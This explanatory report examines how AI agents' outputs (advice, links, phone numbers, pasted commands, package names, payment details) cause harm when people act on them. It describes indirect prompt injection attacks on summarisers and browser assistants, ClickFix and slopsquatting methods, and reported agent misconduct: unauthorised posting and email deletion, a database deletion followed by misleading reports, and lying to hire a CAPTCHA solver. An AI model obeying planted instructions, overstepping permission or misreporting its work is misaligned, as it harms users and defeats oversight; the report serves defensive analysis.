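# Harms that AI agents set up and people complete: links, commands, forms and drafts acted on without checking

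## How an agent's output becomes harmful when a person acts on it

An AI agent is a system, today usually built around a large language model, that reads material, uses tools and produces outputs or actions on a user's behalf. Some of its outputs are handoff artifacts, which have no effect until a person uses them, such as a link to open, a command to run, a form to submit or a draft to send. If the person acts on one without checking it, it can do harm when it is wrong or when an outsider has tampered with what the agent read.

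In March 2026, a Meta engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that another employee had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer to the forum without the engineer's approval, although the answer was meant only for the engineer. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours Meta staff could access company and user data that they had no permission to see. The Information first reported the incident, using internal messages and an incident report. Meta rated the incident SEV1, the second-highest level on its scale, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton said that "no user data was mishandled". According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, the company also said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited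 the access.

The employee knew that the advice came from a machine. A disclaimer in the footer marked the reply as a bot's, and Clayton pointed out that the employee's own comment on the thread showed they knew this, but the label did not prevent the harm. Clayton also said that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". That slightly understates its role, since it also published the response to a whole forum without permission. But the post did not change anyone's access to data until an employee followed the advice. The Verge contrasts the case with one from the month before, when an agent from OpenClaw, an open-source framework for agents that run continuously, deleted emails from a Meta employee's inbox without permission and without anyone's help.

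### The person as deputy

Computer security has long used the term "confused deputy" for a party with legitimate authority that someone else tricks into using it on their behalf. The standard account treats the agent as the deputy. *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat catalogue from OWASP, a non-profit foundation whose lists of software risks many security teams use, describes an agent with wider privileges than its user. An attacker tricks the agent into, for instance, running a database query that the attacker could not run directly. OWASP recommends giving the agent only the privileges its task needs and verifying that the user behind each request has the authority to make it.

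When a person acts on a handoff artifact, the person is the deputy. The outcome at Meta would have been the same if the agent had only been able to post text, because the employee who followed its advice had the access needed to carry it out. As Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, said in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, "It just needed a human to trust its output." Neither of OWASP's remedies addresses this. Reducing the agent's privileges doesn't change the person's, and a check on the person's authority correctly passes because the person is authorized.

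In Meta's case, as in a confused deputy attack, the party with the right to make the change got the idea from someone else. It is not a confused deputy in the strict sense, because nobody was tricking anyone.

### From source to effect

Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues observe in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) that many failures of a language model without tools end at the generated text unless another component or a human acts on it. The same is true of an agent's handoff artifacts. The table traces the five steps from a bad source to a bad effect in the Meta incident and in a teaching example from *Agentic Security* (2026), a set of slides by John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's work on agents.

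| Step | The Meta incident | A fraudulent supplier payment (teaching example) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An error arises, or someone plants a source | The agent reaches a wrong technical answer | An attacker plants a false entry in the agent's memory |
| The agent turns it into an artifact | A written reply with advice | A statement that the payment is safe because the agent has verified the policy requirements |
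| The person receives it | An employee reads it on a work forum | A finance operator reads it |
| The person acts | The employee follows the advice | The operator approves the payment |
| The effect follows | Staff can reach restricted data for almost two hours | The fraudulent payment goes through |

When an attacker starts the chain, they often use indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads to change what it does or says. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) lists webpages, retrieved documents, emails and tool outputs as hiding places. The attack works when the agent doesn't properly separate this untrusted data from legitimate instructions. In the paper's example, a user asks for a summary of a webpage, hidden text on the page sets a different task, and the agent does that task instead. An agent with long-term memory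 may also store the planted text, so that it takes effect later. Sotiropoulos describes an attack on Google's Gemini in which text planted in memory still shaped the answers weeks later. By then, the user is unlikely to connect a strange answer with a document they once opened.

The agent then writes its own answer from what it has read, which helps the attacker more than passing the content on unchanged would. A person who visited the planted page might notice an odd address, clumsy wording or a request unrelated to the page's subject. The agent's answer can omit these warning signs and be written in the same clear prose as its correct answers.

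People are also less wary of an agent than the risk warrants. *Are You Sure?* (2026), an empirical study of how well people perceive risks in agents, explains this with established psychology. The agent saves people mental effort, which encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output with less checking than it needs. Its fluent, confident answers make it seem credible. Its conversational style also leads people to apply, without noticing, the same rules of trust that they apply to other people. For handoff artifacts, the saved effort probably matters most, because someone who checks a suggested command piece by piece loses much of the time the agent was meant to save.

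Automation bias produces errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss problems that the tool did not flag. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) takes this distinction from human factors research, which studies how people work with machines. The employee at Meta made an error of commission. Someone who signs a contract after reading an agent's summary that left out a clause makes an error of omission. This kind of error is harder to find afterwards because there is no bad advice to point to.

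The agent's output takes effect at the point of use, such as a terminal, a browser, a bank or a mail program. The agent often cannot observe what happens there. Its records may stop at the answer it gave, while the records of the bank or the server show an authorised person taking a permitted action.

### Attackers, errors and false reports

It is usually impossible to tell from the last step how the chain began. The supplier payment is a case of agent-mediated deception, in which an attacker compromises an agent to mislead the person who trusts it. The false reassurance helps the attacker get the money, and the attacker can try again with different wording if the first attempt fails.

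At Meta the cause was an ordinary error, and such errors can grow before anyone acts on them. OWASP uses the term "cascading hallucinations" for false statements that an agent stores in memory or passes to other agents, which then build on them as fact. A person who receives the final output may find that several sources agree and seem independent, when all of them come from the same mistake.

An agent can also misreport its own work. OWASP lists deceptive behaviour as a separate threat from hallucination because it can arise from the agent's reasoning towards a goal, without an attacker or a random error. At Replit, which sells an AI coding tool, an agent deleted a production database and then, by Sotiropoulos's account, gave misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion. The agent carried out the deletion itself, but the false report was a handoff artifact, since a person who believes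 it will not start a recovery. OWASP also cites an agent that could not solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out, and hired a person to solve it by falsely claiming to have a vision impairment.

The origin of a harmful output affects which defences work. A filter for hidden instructions in incoming material can stop some attacks, but it has nothing to find when the agent has made a mistake or misreported what it did. Asking the agent to double-check its answer may catch a mistake, but it is a poor test when an attacker is influencing the agent, because the attacker can influence the second answer too. Checking the artifact itself, such as where a link leads or which account a payment goes to, works the same way whatever the origin. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026), a design for approval screens, similarly relies on other defences to reduce how often an agent attempts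 a malicious action, and uses the card to ensure that the user confirms any attempted action against the facts. The card does not stop an agent from being misled in what it only reads and reports, and it cannot help a user whom someone has persuaded to request the malicious action.

### Phishing, agents acting alone, and OWASP's definition

Phishing also ends with a person clicking a link or paying an invoice, but the phisher typically arrives as a stranger, sometimes posing as someone familiar. Companies train staff to distrust unexpected messages, mail filters examine the sender, and the recipient has some reason to wonder why the message came. An agent's answer, however, comes because the user asked for it, from a tool that the user or the employer chose. According to the "Human Manipulation" entry in OWASP's catalogue, the trust between user and agent lowers scepticism and increases reliance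 on the agent's responses. One of the listed countermeasures is to limit the agent's ability to print links, which would remove one class of handoff artifact but would clearly make the agent less useful for research.

In other attacks, the agent does everything itself. Sotiropoulos describes a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot, in which an attacker sends an email with hidden instructions into an organisation. When a user later asks for a summary of the thread, the agent gathers earlier emails and attachments and sends them out, without the user clicking on anything. A firm limit on what the agent may send, and to whom, would block this attack, but no such limit would have kept the employee at Meta from carrying out the advice.

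Approval prompts fall between an agent acting alone and a person acting on its output, because the agent performs the act but only after a person allows it. Findings about these prompts also apply to handoff artifacts, with one important difference. The software behind a prompt holds the pending action and can display it, but it no longer controls a command that someone has copied into a terminal.

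The Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) developed with more than 100 experts and published on 9 December 2025, has a separate entry for the exploitation of people's trust, ASI09, "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation". OWASP defines this as attackers using deception, emotional manipulation or "fake explainability" to exploit users' "over-trust in agent outputs", which results in "unsafe or fraudulent human approvals". Sotiropoulos's slides reproduce the definition, and Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* reprints it in nearly the same words. The supplier payment illustrates fake explainability, since the operator receives a reason for approving that sounds like the result of a procedure, but an attacker has corrupted that procedure. SC Media reports that OWASP also warns that authority bias and "perceived expertise" can be used to get people to approve harmful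 actions.

The definition requires an attacker, so it excludes the Meta incident. It also describes what the person does as approval, a word that fits a payment better than a command somebody pastes into a terminal. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), which announced the list, uses looser wording: "Confident, polished explanations misled human operators into approving harmful actions". This wording doesn't mention an attacker and comes closer to covering the whole problem.

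Researchers have tested threats between humans and agents less than other threats, at least in the literature that Baek and colleagues reviewed. They drew on 66 studies and looked closely at 22 that ran attacks on agents and released code, prompts or data. The evidence was mainly about attacks through prompts, memory and tools, mostly on single agents. They caution that this describes their selection and does not prove a gap in all research.

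### What a human check needs in order to work

Clayton told The Verge that the incident would not have happened had the engineer "known better, or did other checks". That is probably true, but it helps a designer only if a check had a fair chance of succeeding. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which putting a person in the loop makes a system more accountable only if that person has the power to intervene, evidence to judge by, enough time and a workable interface. In its cyber-defence counterexample, an operator under time pressure gets an "approve" button and a generated summary but cannot see the evidence or the alternatives, and so is there to take the blame.

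For a handoff artifact, the standard requires that the person see what will really happen, be able to tell harmful from harmless, be paying attention, and be able to stop. The check fails if any of these four conditions fails, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose, hypothetically, that each condition holds 80 per cent of the time, given that the ones before it hold. The check then catches about 41 per cent of harmful artifacts (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Making one condition perfect raises that only to 51 per cent, so a single excellent defence can still let many harmful artifacts through.

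**Seeing what will happen** requires a display of the actual action. The agent's own description is not enough, because whatever corrupted the action can corrupt the description too. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks in agents' tasks, using modelled approvers rather than real people. The agent requested the attacker's action while claiming to do what the user had asked. When the approval card showed only the agent's account, 54 per cent of the attacks succeeded. When the card also showed the real pending action, the figure fell to 3 per cent for an approver who compared the details exactly. It stayed at 54 per cent for an approver who believed the agent's account whenever it was shown, and fell to 5 per cent when that account was removed from the card. Real people will fall somewhere between these two approvers, but the experiment cannot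 show where. The defence for this condition is faithful display, which aims for consent integrity, meaning that what a person approves is exactly what then happens.

A person can see an action accurately and still be unable to **judge it**. The finance operator may have the full account number on screen and not know whether it belongs to the supplier. This is a particular problem with agents because people often give them tasks they could not do themselves. Explanations do not reliably help. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other work in which they reduced it when verifying the AI's output was easy compared with solving the task alone. Provenance, a record of where an output or part of it came from, can make verifying easier. For example, an account number from a signed contract deserves different treatment from one that arrived in an email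 this morning. The agent or its interface can also attach a flag, a warning that acting on a particular output could do harm, and include the reason for concern.

**Attention** is the condition designers most often take for granted. Lisanne Bainbridge observed in 1983 that automation leaves people with monitoring, the role they are worst at, and *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) applies this point to agents. Attackers can also overwhelm the human reviewer, which OWASP lists as a separate threat. Flags help with attention too if they are rare, because people tend to pay less attention to warnings they see often, an effect called habituation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in 2021 that making people commit to a decision before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance, but that people prefer and trust designs that don't do this. A company that tunes its agent to user ratings will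 therefore tend to remove this safeguard.

**Being able to stop** means being free to leave a link or a draft alone. A deadline, or the lack of another way to get the job done, may make that difficult, and some artifacts take effect at the first click, when it is too late to reconsider. Institutions can weaken this condition too. Ben Green argued in 2022 that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms work in practice as rubber stamps. The best protection is a check at the point of use, such as a bank that holds a payment to a new payee or a terminal that requires confirmation before it runs a pasted command. At Meta, a rule that a second engineer must review any change opening user data to more staff would have given the company another chance to catch the error, even if the first engineer never doubted the advice.

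## Tracing harm through links, phone numbers and commands that people copy

The employee at Meta had to read advice and work out how to apply it. Someone given a link, a phone number, a command or the name of a software package only has to click, dial or paste. These are also hard to judge by eye, since a scammer's phone number looks like any other. Much of the evidence comes from chatbots, email summarisers and AI search answers, which do less than a full agent. But an agent that searches the web or reads a mailbox uses the same material and gives people the same kinds of output.

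### False alerts from summarisers and browser assistants

In July 2025 Mozilla's 0din, a programme that pays researchers for finding flaws in AI systems, published an attack on Gemini, the AI model in Google's Workspace office software. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes how an attacker who controls only the body of an email adds an instruction in white, zero-size type, which the recipient sees as blank space. The email needs no link or attachment, so a spam filter has little to detect. When the recipient clicks the button for a summary, Gemini also reads the hidden text and ends the summary with a warning about a compromised Gmail password and a phone number to call.

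The person sees what looks like a security alert from Google, inside a Google product. Someone who went back to the email would find no such alert, but might not think that odd, because a notice from Google would not be part of the sender's message. The demonstration ended with the summary, so it is a prediction that the recipient would then call and give away the password. Google said it had seen no evidence of the attack in the wild and was strengthening its defences (TechBriefly, 2025). A writer for Startup Daily tested the flaw further and found that an attacker could control the output more precisely than in 0din's example.

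*HashJack*, by Simonovich (2025) of the network security company Cato Networks, describes an attack that plants text in a web address instead of a message. The part of an address after the # sign, called the fragment, stays in the browser, which normally uses it to jump to a place on the page. Some browsers with built-in AI assistants passed the whole address to the assistant, including the fragment. An attacker could therefore add instructions after the # in a real bank's address and circulate the link. The bank's page is unchanged, and neither the bank's server nor a network filter receives the fragment. When a person on the genuine site asks the assistant an ordinary question, perhaps about new services, the answer includes a support number, a WhatsApp group or a login link that belongs to the attacker.

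Simonovich tested six scenarios on demonstration sites, using Perplexity's Comet, Microsoft's Copilot for Edge and Google's Gemini for Chrome. Five could cause harm only if a person acted on the answer: false support contacts, invented market news, steps for installing malware, a changed drug dose and a fake login link. All three assistants produced the misleading text in these five. In the sixth, Comet sent account data to the attacker without any help from the user. Edge asked for confirmation before it opened a link, and Chrome often turned the link into a Google search. Both measures reduce the harm from links, but not from a false phone number or a changed dose, which people read from the screen.

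The attack failed on Claude for Chrome and OpenAI's Atlas. Microsoft reported a fix in October 2025. Perplexity's bug-reporting service first closed the case as "Not Applicable", but Perplexity finished a fix in November. Google marked the report "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)", and the problem remained when Cato published on 25 November. Cato demonstrated the attack only in its own tests, and a real attacker would still have to get people to open the doctored link.

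### Web addresses that a model gets wrong

A model can also give out a bad address without any attacker's help. For Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, researchers asked models of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands, using words an ordinary user might choose, such as a request for the right site after losing a bookmark. The answers contained 97 different domains, of which 64 belonged to the right brand, 5 belonged to unrelated businesses, and 28 were unregistered, parked or empty. The danger comes mainly from the last group, because a criminal who registers one of those names can put up a copy of the brand's login page and wait for the model to send people there. ThaiCERT's *Experts Warn of New Phishing Threats Using LLMs* repeated the warning in July 2025.

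A test by Netcraft, which sells phishing detection, shows that models invent login addresses, but not how often a user would be given one. Netcraft concludes that more than one in three users could be sent to a site the brand does not own. Its results do not support that, because it counted distinct domains rather than answers. If a model gave the right address 95 times and five different wrong ones once each, five of its six addresses would be wrong, but only 5 per cent of its answers.

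Netcraft also found a live case in which the AI search engine Perplexity, when asked for the Wells Fargo login page, listed an imitation of the bank's site first and the real site further down. The imitation was hosted on Google's free website builder. Netcraft does not report that anyone entered a password there.

*AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports a test in which the company Podqi asked chatbots questions about some 151 brands, such as where to buy a brand or what its regional websites were. Risky sites appeared in 15 per cent of Perplexity's answers, 8 per cent of ChatGPT's and 4 per cent of Gemini's. Podqi counted imitations of real retailers, revived versions of defunct ones and sellers of knock-offs as risky, so the buyer's loss could range from a poor copy of a shoe to a stolen card number. The answers with a risky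 site recommended it in 57 per cent of cases, showed it without comment in 34 per cent and warned the shopper away in 9 per cent.

Smaller brands did worse in both tests. Netcraft attributes this to their appearing less often in training data, which is plausible but untested. If so, customers of a credit union or a small shop would get the least reliable addresses, and they are also less likely to know the right one from memory.

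Web addresses inside computer code are easier still to overlook. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) had some models write more than 265,000 programming requests and others write programs in reply. On average, 4.2 per cent of the programs contained a malicious web address, ranging from 3.19 to 5.94 per cent depending on the pair of models. Machine-written requests may differ from what developers ask, so the rate in daily use could be lower. Most of the flagged domains were already in scam databases, so a simple lookup would have caught them.

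Attackers also plant such addresses. Netcraft describes a fake programming interface for Solana, a cryptocurrency network, that sent users' payments to the attacker's wallet. The attacker promoted it with tutorials, forum answers and dozens of code repositories under invented identities, apparently so that AI coding assistants would pick it up. At least five developers copied the code into their own public projects. Some of those projects show signs of having been built with AI coding tools, but that is weak evidence that an assistant suggested the fake interface.

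### Support numbers that connect to scammers

A careful person can read the domain name in a web address, but a phone number has nothing comparable, and whoever answers can keep persuading the caller. More ordinary people have lost money through phone numbers than through links or commands.

Willison (2024) describes an early case in which a man searching for Facebook support found a suspicious phone number and asked Meta's own chatbot whether it was genuine. The chatbot made up a confirmation that the number was genuine, but it belonged to a scammer.

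By 2025, false phone numbers were appearing in AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google places above its search results. The OECD incident record *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025) lists financial losses and unauthorised charges among people who called them. Android Authority names one user, the business owner Alex Rivlin, who had been trying to reach the cruise line Royal Caribbean.

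Scammers get false customer service numbers into AI answers by breaking into the websites of universities, charities, museums and government bodies and uploading PDF files full of brand names and those numbers, as Couch-Friedman describes in *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (2026). The files are hidden from the sites' administrators, but Google's search engine can still find them, and Google's AI answers then present the numbers as official. The security company Aurascape reported in a statement carried by Business Wire that Google's AI Overview had given several fraudulent numbers for the airline Emirates, along with step-by-step booking instructions.

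The planted files contain false facts, which the model repeats as it would repeat true ones. The files don't need to include instructions to the model, so a defence that looks for indirect prompt injection will miss them.

Couch-Friedman's main example shows why a sensible person might call a number found through a search. Marcia Hannon was rearranging a trip with Swiss International Air Lines for six travellers in their seventies and eighties. The phone number on the tickets no longer worked, and after more than an hour she had not moved up the airline's chat queue. She searched Google and dialled the number it displayed. A man answered immediately, offered to change the tickets and emailed her a card authorisation with the Swiss logo. She signed it, and a merchant with no connection to the airline tried to charge $4,500 to her card. American Express flagged the charge as suspicious and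 did not approve it, so a check at the point of use stopped the payment after she had consented to it.

Three Israeli researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, tried to measure the scale of these attacks. According to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026), their detection system found active attacks on 374 brands, mostly airlines, travel platforms and banks. The attackers put emojis and unusual characters into the phone numbers to get past filters, but AI systems still read them as numbers. Taking down a post helps little, because AI systems continue to use cached copies in their answers. Callers reach a professional-sounding call centre that may do what they ask but charges far more than the official rate, and some callers may never realise what happened.

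The figure of 374 counts brands whose customers the attackers were trying to reach, not false answers or victims. It is also not always clear which victims relied on AI, because scammers plant phone numbers in ordinary search results too, and these can appear on the same page as AI answers. Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* reports a rate from the marketing agency's own test, but an incorrect number does not necessarily lead to a scammer.

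The researchers also contacted the security teams of some of the affected brands. Most said the problem was not theirs to fix, since nobody had broken into their systems. Google and OpenAI did not accept that the reports described a security flaw either. Google replied that misleading AI-generated information was "out of scope" for its reward programme. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible" because a model's answers vary from one query to the next. They do vary, but that makes the problem worse for users, who can't assume that a second person asking the same question will see the same number.

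### Commands that people paste

ClickFix is a trick in which an attacker persuades people to infect their own computers. A page presents a problem, such as a failed check that the visitor is human or a program that needs installing, and offers a command that will supposedly fix it. The victim pastes the command into a terminal, a window for typing commands, and runs it, so the attacker doesn't need access to the machine. The command downloads malware, usually an infostealer, which collects passwords and other valuable data, according to Malwarebytes' *Fake Claude search results lure Mac users into ClickFix attack* (2026).

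The security company CloudSEK showed that an AI summariser can deliver a ClickFix command to a user. It built a web page with harmless visible text about nerve and muscle signals. The page also contained hidden ClickFix steps, repeated dozens of times to outweigh the visible text, and a hidden instruction to output only those steps. When a user asked Sider.ai, a commercial AI tool, to summarise the page, it gave directions to open a Windows dialog, paste a command and press Enter. Most summaries contained only these directions, but some also described the visible text, which would have given an attentive reader a hint that something was wrong.

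CloudSEK used a harmless test command, and nobody outside the team followed the steps. A summariser the researchers built gave the same result, but they tested only a few tools and give no success rate. They expect that better wording could bring the rate close to 100 per cent, but have not shown this. The attack depends on a summariser that reads the page's raw code, so removing invisible text first should block this version.

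Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* describes an infected Mac that the security company investigated on 5 December 2025. The owner had searched Google for how to clear disk space. Near the top of the results were two shared conversations, one with ChatGPT and one with xAI's chatbot, Grok. The owner opened the ChatGPT conversation, a genuine one on OpenAI's own site that an attacker had created. It gave numbered steps and assurances that the procedure was safe for personal data. The owner ran the command it supplied, which installed AMOS, an infostealer for Macs.

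The command fetched a script that asked for the system password in a prompt without the branding of a genuine macOS dialog. The owner had a second chance to stop here, but a maintenance task can plausibly require a password, and the owner typed it in. The script used the password to take full control of the machine, and no security warning appeared at any stage. AMOS can collect saved passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and the version Huntress found would also replace two wallet applications with copies that ask for the owner's recovery phrase.

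The attacker chooses prompts that get a chatbot to write such a guide. Malwarebytes' *Google ads funnel Mac users to poisoned AI chats* explains that the attacker can then trim the conversation, so the public link shows a short, helpful exchange and hides how it came about. Readers mistake the attacker's text for the AI's own advice, as IT Brew (2025) also notes.

Huntress says the incident was not ClickFix, because there was no fake human-verification prompt. Malwarebytes uses the term for any scheme that gets people to run a harmful command themselves, which includes the December case. For someone building an agent, it matters more that the victim read a stranger's conversation and that nobody had compromised an assistant the victim was using. The case is therefore related to, but distinct from, agent-mediated deception, in which the attack goes through the victim's own agent. The two could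 easily combine, since an agent asked to clear disk space might search the web, find the same conversation and recommend the same command.

In 2026 the method moved to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* follows one operation from 8 April to 14 June. The operators bought Google ads aimed at people looking for AI developer tools, who are used to installing software by pasting commands. At first the ads led to imitation download pages. From 6 May they led to shared chats on claude.ai, some of which posed as Apple Support and told visitors to open the terminal and paste a command. The command installed MacSync, another infostealer. Checking the address would not have helped visitors spot these chats, because they were on the real claude.ai site. After Trend Micro reported the chats, Anthropic disabled them,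 banned the accounts and began adding protections to the sharing feature.

Trend Micro's figures for the six waves add up to 2,530 "traffic hits", which are visits to the pages. About a quarter of these, 626, went to the shared chats. We don't know how many visitors pasted the command, so Trend Micro overstates what it measured when it speaks of more than 2,000 victims. Its percentages of victims by country use the same total.

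*Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected*, by Azerbaijan's government cybersecurity team, describes a related campaign that used a download instead of a command. People who searched for ChatGPT followed an ad to a shared page on chatgpt.com. The page falsely said that the web version was down and offered malware disguised as the desktop application. The attackers used the chatbot's website only as a trusted place to host their text.

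### Invented package names

Most programs rely on packages, which are bundles of reusable code that developers install by name from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A model that writes code often includes the command to install a package, and sometimes that package does not exist. If a developer runs the command, the registry normally returns an error and no harm follows.

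An attacker can register a package name that a model has invented, a practice called slopsquatting. Churilov (2026) describes the steps in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*. The attacker asks a model many programming questions, collects the package names it invents and uploads a malicious package under one of them. Neither registry reviews first-time uploads. When the model later suggests the same name to a developer, the install command now succeeds and runs the attacker's code. The attacker never contacts the developer or tampers with the model. Churilov estimates that a large search for invented names would cost about $1,160.

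In a study for the 2025 USENIX Security conference, Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models from 2023 and 2024 named software packages that did not exist. They put roughly 40,000 questions to 16 models and collected 576,000 code samples. Some questions came from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the others. *PackMonitor* (2026) also summarises this design. On average, 5.2 per cent of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7 per cent for open models. The models produced 205,474 invented names in total, and 81 per cent of those names were each produced by only one model.

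Churilov repeated the experiment in April 2026 with the same questions and five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of package mentions were invented names, about the same rate as the better commercial models of 2024. DeepSeek's open model was no longer worse than the rest. Between 2.2 and 3.4 per cent of answers contained at least one invented name, so a developer who asks for code a hundred times can expect two or three such answers.

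Small models that people run on their own computers invent package names much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, several of them very small, which invented 24.7 per cent of the Python packages they named. Letting them retrieve relevant information first reduced this to 11.5 per cent.

Repetition matters more to an attacker than the overall rate of invented package names, because a name that a model produces only once will catch nobody. *WildCode Revisited* (2025), which used prompts from real conversations with chatbots, found that newer models invent fewer packages and that most of the mistakes are one-offs. Churilov, however, found that all five of his models invented the same 104 names. By his counts, these were fewer than 5 per cent of the 2,282 distinct names but made up about 42 per cent of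 all the invented mentions. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models at once. Some are unavailable, because the registries block certain names and an organisation controls four of them.

Within about six months, someone had registered only 25 of the 2,282 names, about 1 per cent. At least one of the packages carried malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and some may have been registered by researchers or defenders, who also reserve names. His list had accidentally been public during those months. The published names were registered no faster than the rest, although the sample could have revealed only a large effect.

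These figures understate one part of the danger because they leave out names that somebody had already taken. Churilov counts a name as invented only if no package had it when the model answered, which is reasonable for measuring what attackers could still register. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the wrong names from small local models already existed on PyPI, as low-quality squats or lookalikes. Churilov separately lists at least 23 names suggested by his models that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

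His tests also left out agents that can look things up. An agent that checks the registry before suggesting a package would avoid names that do not exist. But once an attacker has registered one of those names, the same check will find it, and could even make the agent more confident.

### What copying removes

When a person copies text out of an agent's answer, they leave behind its context, including the source and any hedge or warning. A terminal receives the command from an authorised user and has no record that it came from a chatbot, or whose chatbot it was. Protections tied to the earlier steps no longer apply either. IT Brew points out that a browser's defences against dangerous downloads do not apply if the browser downloads nothing. According to Huntress, Gatekeeper, the macOS feature that checks downloaded applications, does not inspect pasted commands. Apple's paste blocking addresses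 that gap. With a phone number, the loss is more complete, because once someone answers, the scammer supplies all the context. Hannon's email with the airline's logo, for example, came from the man she was asking for help.

What the person sees can also differ from what takes effect. A link has a visible label and a separate destination, and HashJack used this to show reassuring words over an attacker's address. In the Mac campaigns, the harmful part of the command was encoded as a string of letters and digits for the computer to decode, so victims could see every character they copied but understand only the friendly explanation around it. An invented package name can be mistaken for a real one without any such disguise. More than half of the 104 names that every one of Churilov's models invented differed from a real package's name by one character.

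A web page can also put text on the clipboard that differs from the text on the screen. A "copy" button runs whatever code the page's author wrote for it, and the person can notice the difference only by reading the command again after pasting. The campaigns that Huntress and Trend Micro documented did not need to do this, because a visible encoded command worked well enough.

Some of the best-known attacks have been shown only in demonstrations, but people have lost money to the false support numbers, which take little technical skill.

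| Artifact | What the person does | Effect | Strength of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False security alert in an email summary | Calls the number and gives away a password | Attacker takes over the account | Laboratory demonstration (Figueroa); Google reported no use in the wild |
| Contact or login link added by a browser assistant | Calls, or logs in through the link | Stolen password or money | Laboratory demonstration on three products (Simonovich) |
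| Wrong login address | Enters a password | Stolen password, if a criminal holds the domain | Measured in model answers, plus one live phishing link (Netcraft); no known victim |
| Link to a risky shop | Pays | Lost money, stolen card details or a knock-off | Measured in chatbot answers (Landymore); losses not measured |
| False support number | Calls and authorises a charge | Fraudulent or inflated charges | Real victims (OECD, Couch-Friedman); the share due to AI answers is unclear |
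| Command in a summary of a doctored page | Pastes and runs it | Malware | Laboratory demonstration with a harmless command (CloudSEK) |
| Command in a shared AI chat | Pastes and runs it | Stolen passwords and wallet data | One infection examined in detail (Huntress); a later campaign with visits counted but not infections (Trend Micro) |
| Invented package name | Installs the package | Attacker's code runs on the developer's machine | Invention well measured, registration rare, one new package with malware (Churilov); no known victim |

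## Tracing harm through forms, payments, drafts and files that people submit

A form, payment, legal brief or piece of code usually goes to someone else under the name or authority of the person who submits it, whereas a command pasted into a terminal mostly endangers the person's own machine. The recipient treats what they receive as that person's own work, so the harm can reach people who never used an agent, and the person has to answer for words or numbers they may not have read. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to partially refund the Australian government for a $440,000 report that contained several errors, after admitting that it had used generative AI to help produce it (Willison, 2025).

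### Why one wrong field is easy to miss

A command is usually short enough that someone who doubts it can look up each part, but a customs declaration or a supplier record may have forty fields. An agent will usually fill in nearly all of them correctly. When the person sees that their name and address are right, they become more confident about the rest, including an account number that the agent may have taken from a different source. An attacker needs to change only that number and benefits from leaving the other fields correct.

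Suppose an agent fills in each field correctly 99 per cent of the time and errors are independent. A form with forty fields then has about a 33 per cent chance of at least one error. If exactly one field is wrong and the person checks five at random, they have a one in eight chance of finding it. In practice they may do worse, because the easiest fields to check are the ones they know by heart, and an agent rarely gets those wrong. Checking all forty against the original documents could take about as long as filling in the form by hand.

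A wrong value can also look right. A wrong account number can have the correct number of digits, so the website accepts it. Some forms submit values that the page never displays.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that could produce this kind of error. The agent carries on with the user's task but uses the attacker's data, rather than following hidden instructions. For example, an attacker sends an email whose body imitates the format in which the agent receives its mail. The mail program treats it as one message from a stranger, but the model reads it as two, the second apparently from someone the user knows. If the user has asked the agent to fill in a payment form with details from that person, the agent could enter the attacker's account number.

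Against the strongest defences tested, ordinary hidden instructions succeeded at most 0.7 per cent of the time, while the data attack succeeded up to 50 per cent. Like the planted phone numbers, the false data contains no instruction for those defences to catch. The main demonstrations involved clicks, commands and code, so the payment form example is an extrapolation.

### Payments to an attacker's account

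At the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, showed how an attacker could change the bank details that Microsoft's Copilot gave a user. The attacker sent the victim an email containing hidden instructions. TechTarget's *Zenity CTO on dangers of Microsoft Copilot prompt injections* explains that the victim did not need to open the email, because Copilot reads the mailbox to answer questions. When the victim asked for the bank details, Copilot gave the attacker's instead of the real ones. The attacker had to guess roughly what the victim would ask, but not the exact words.

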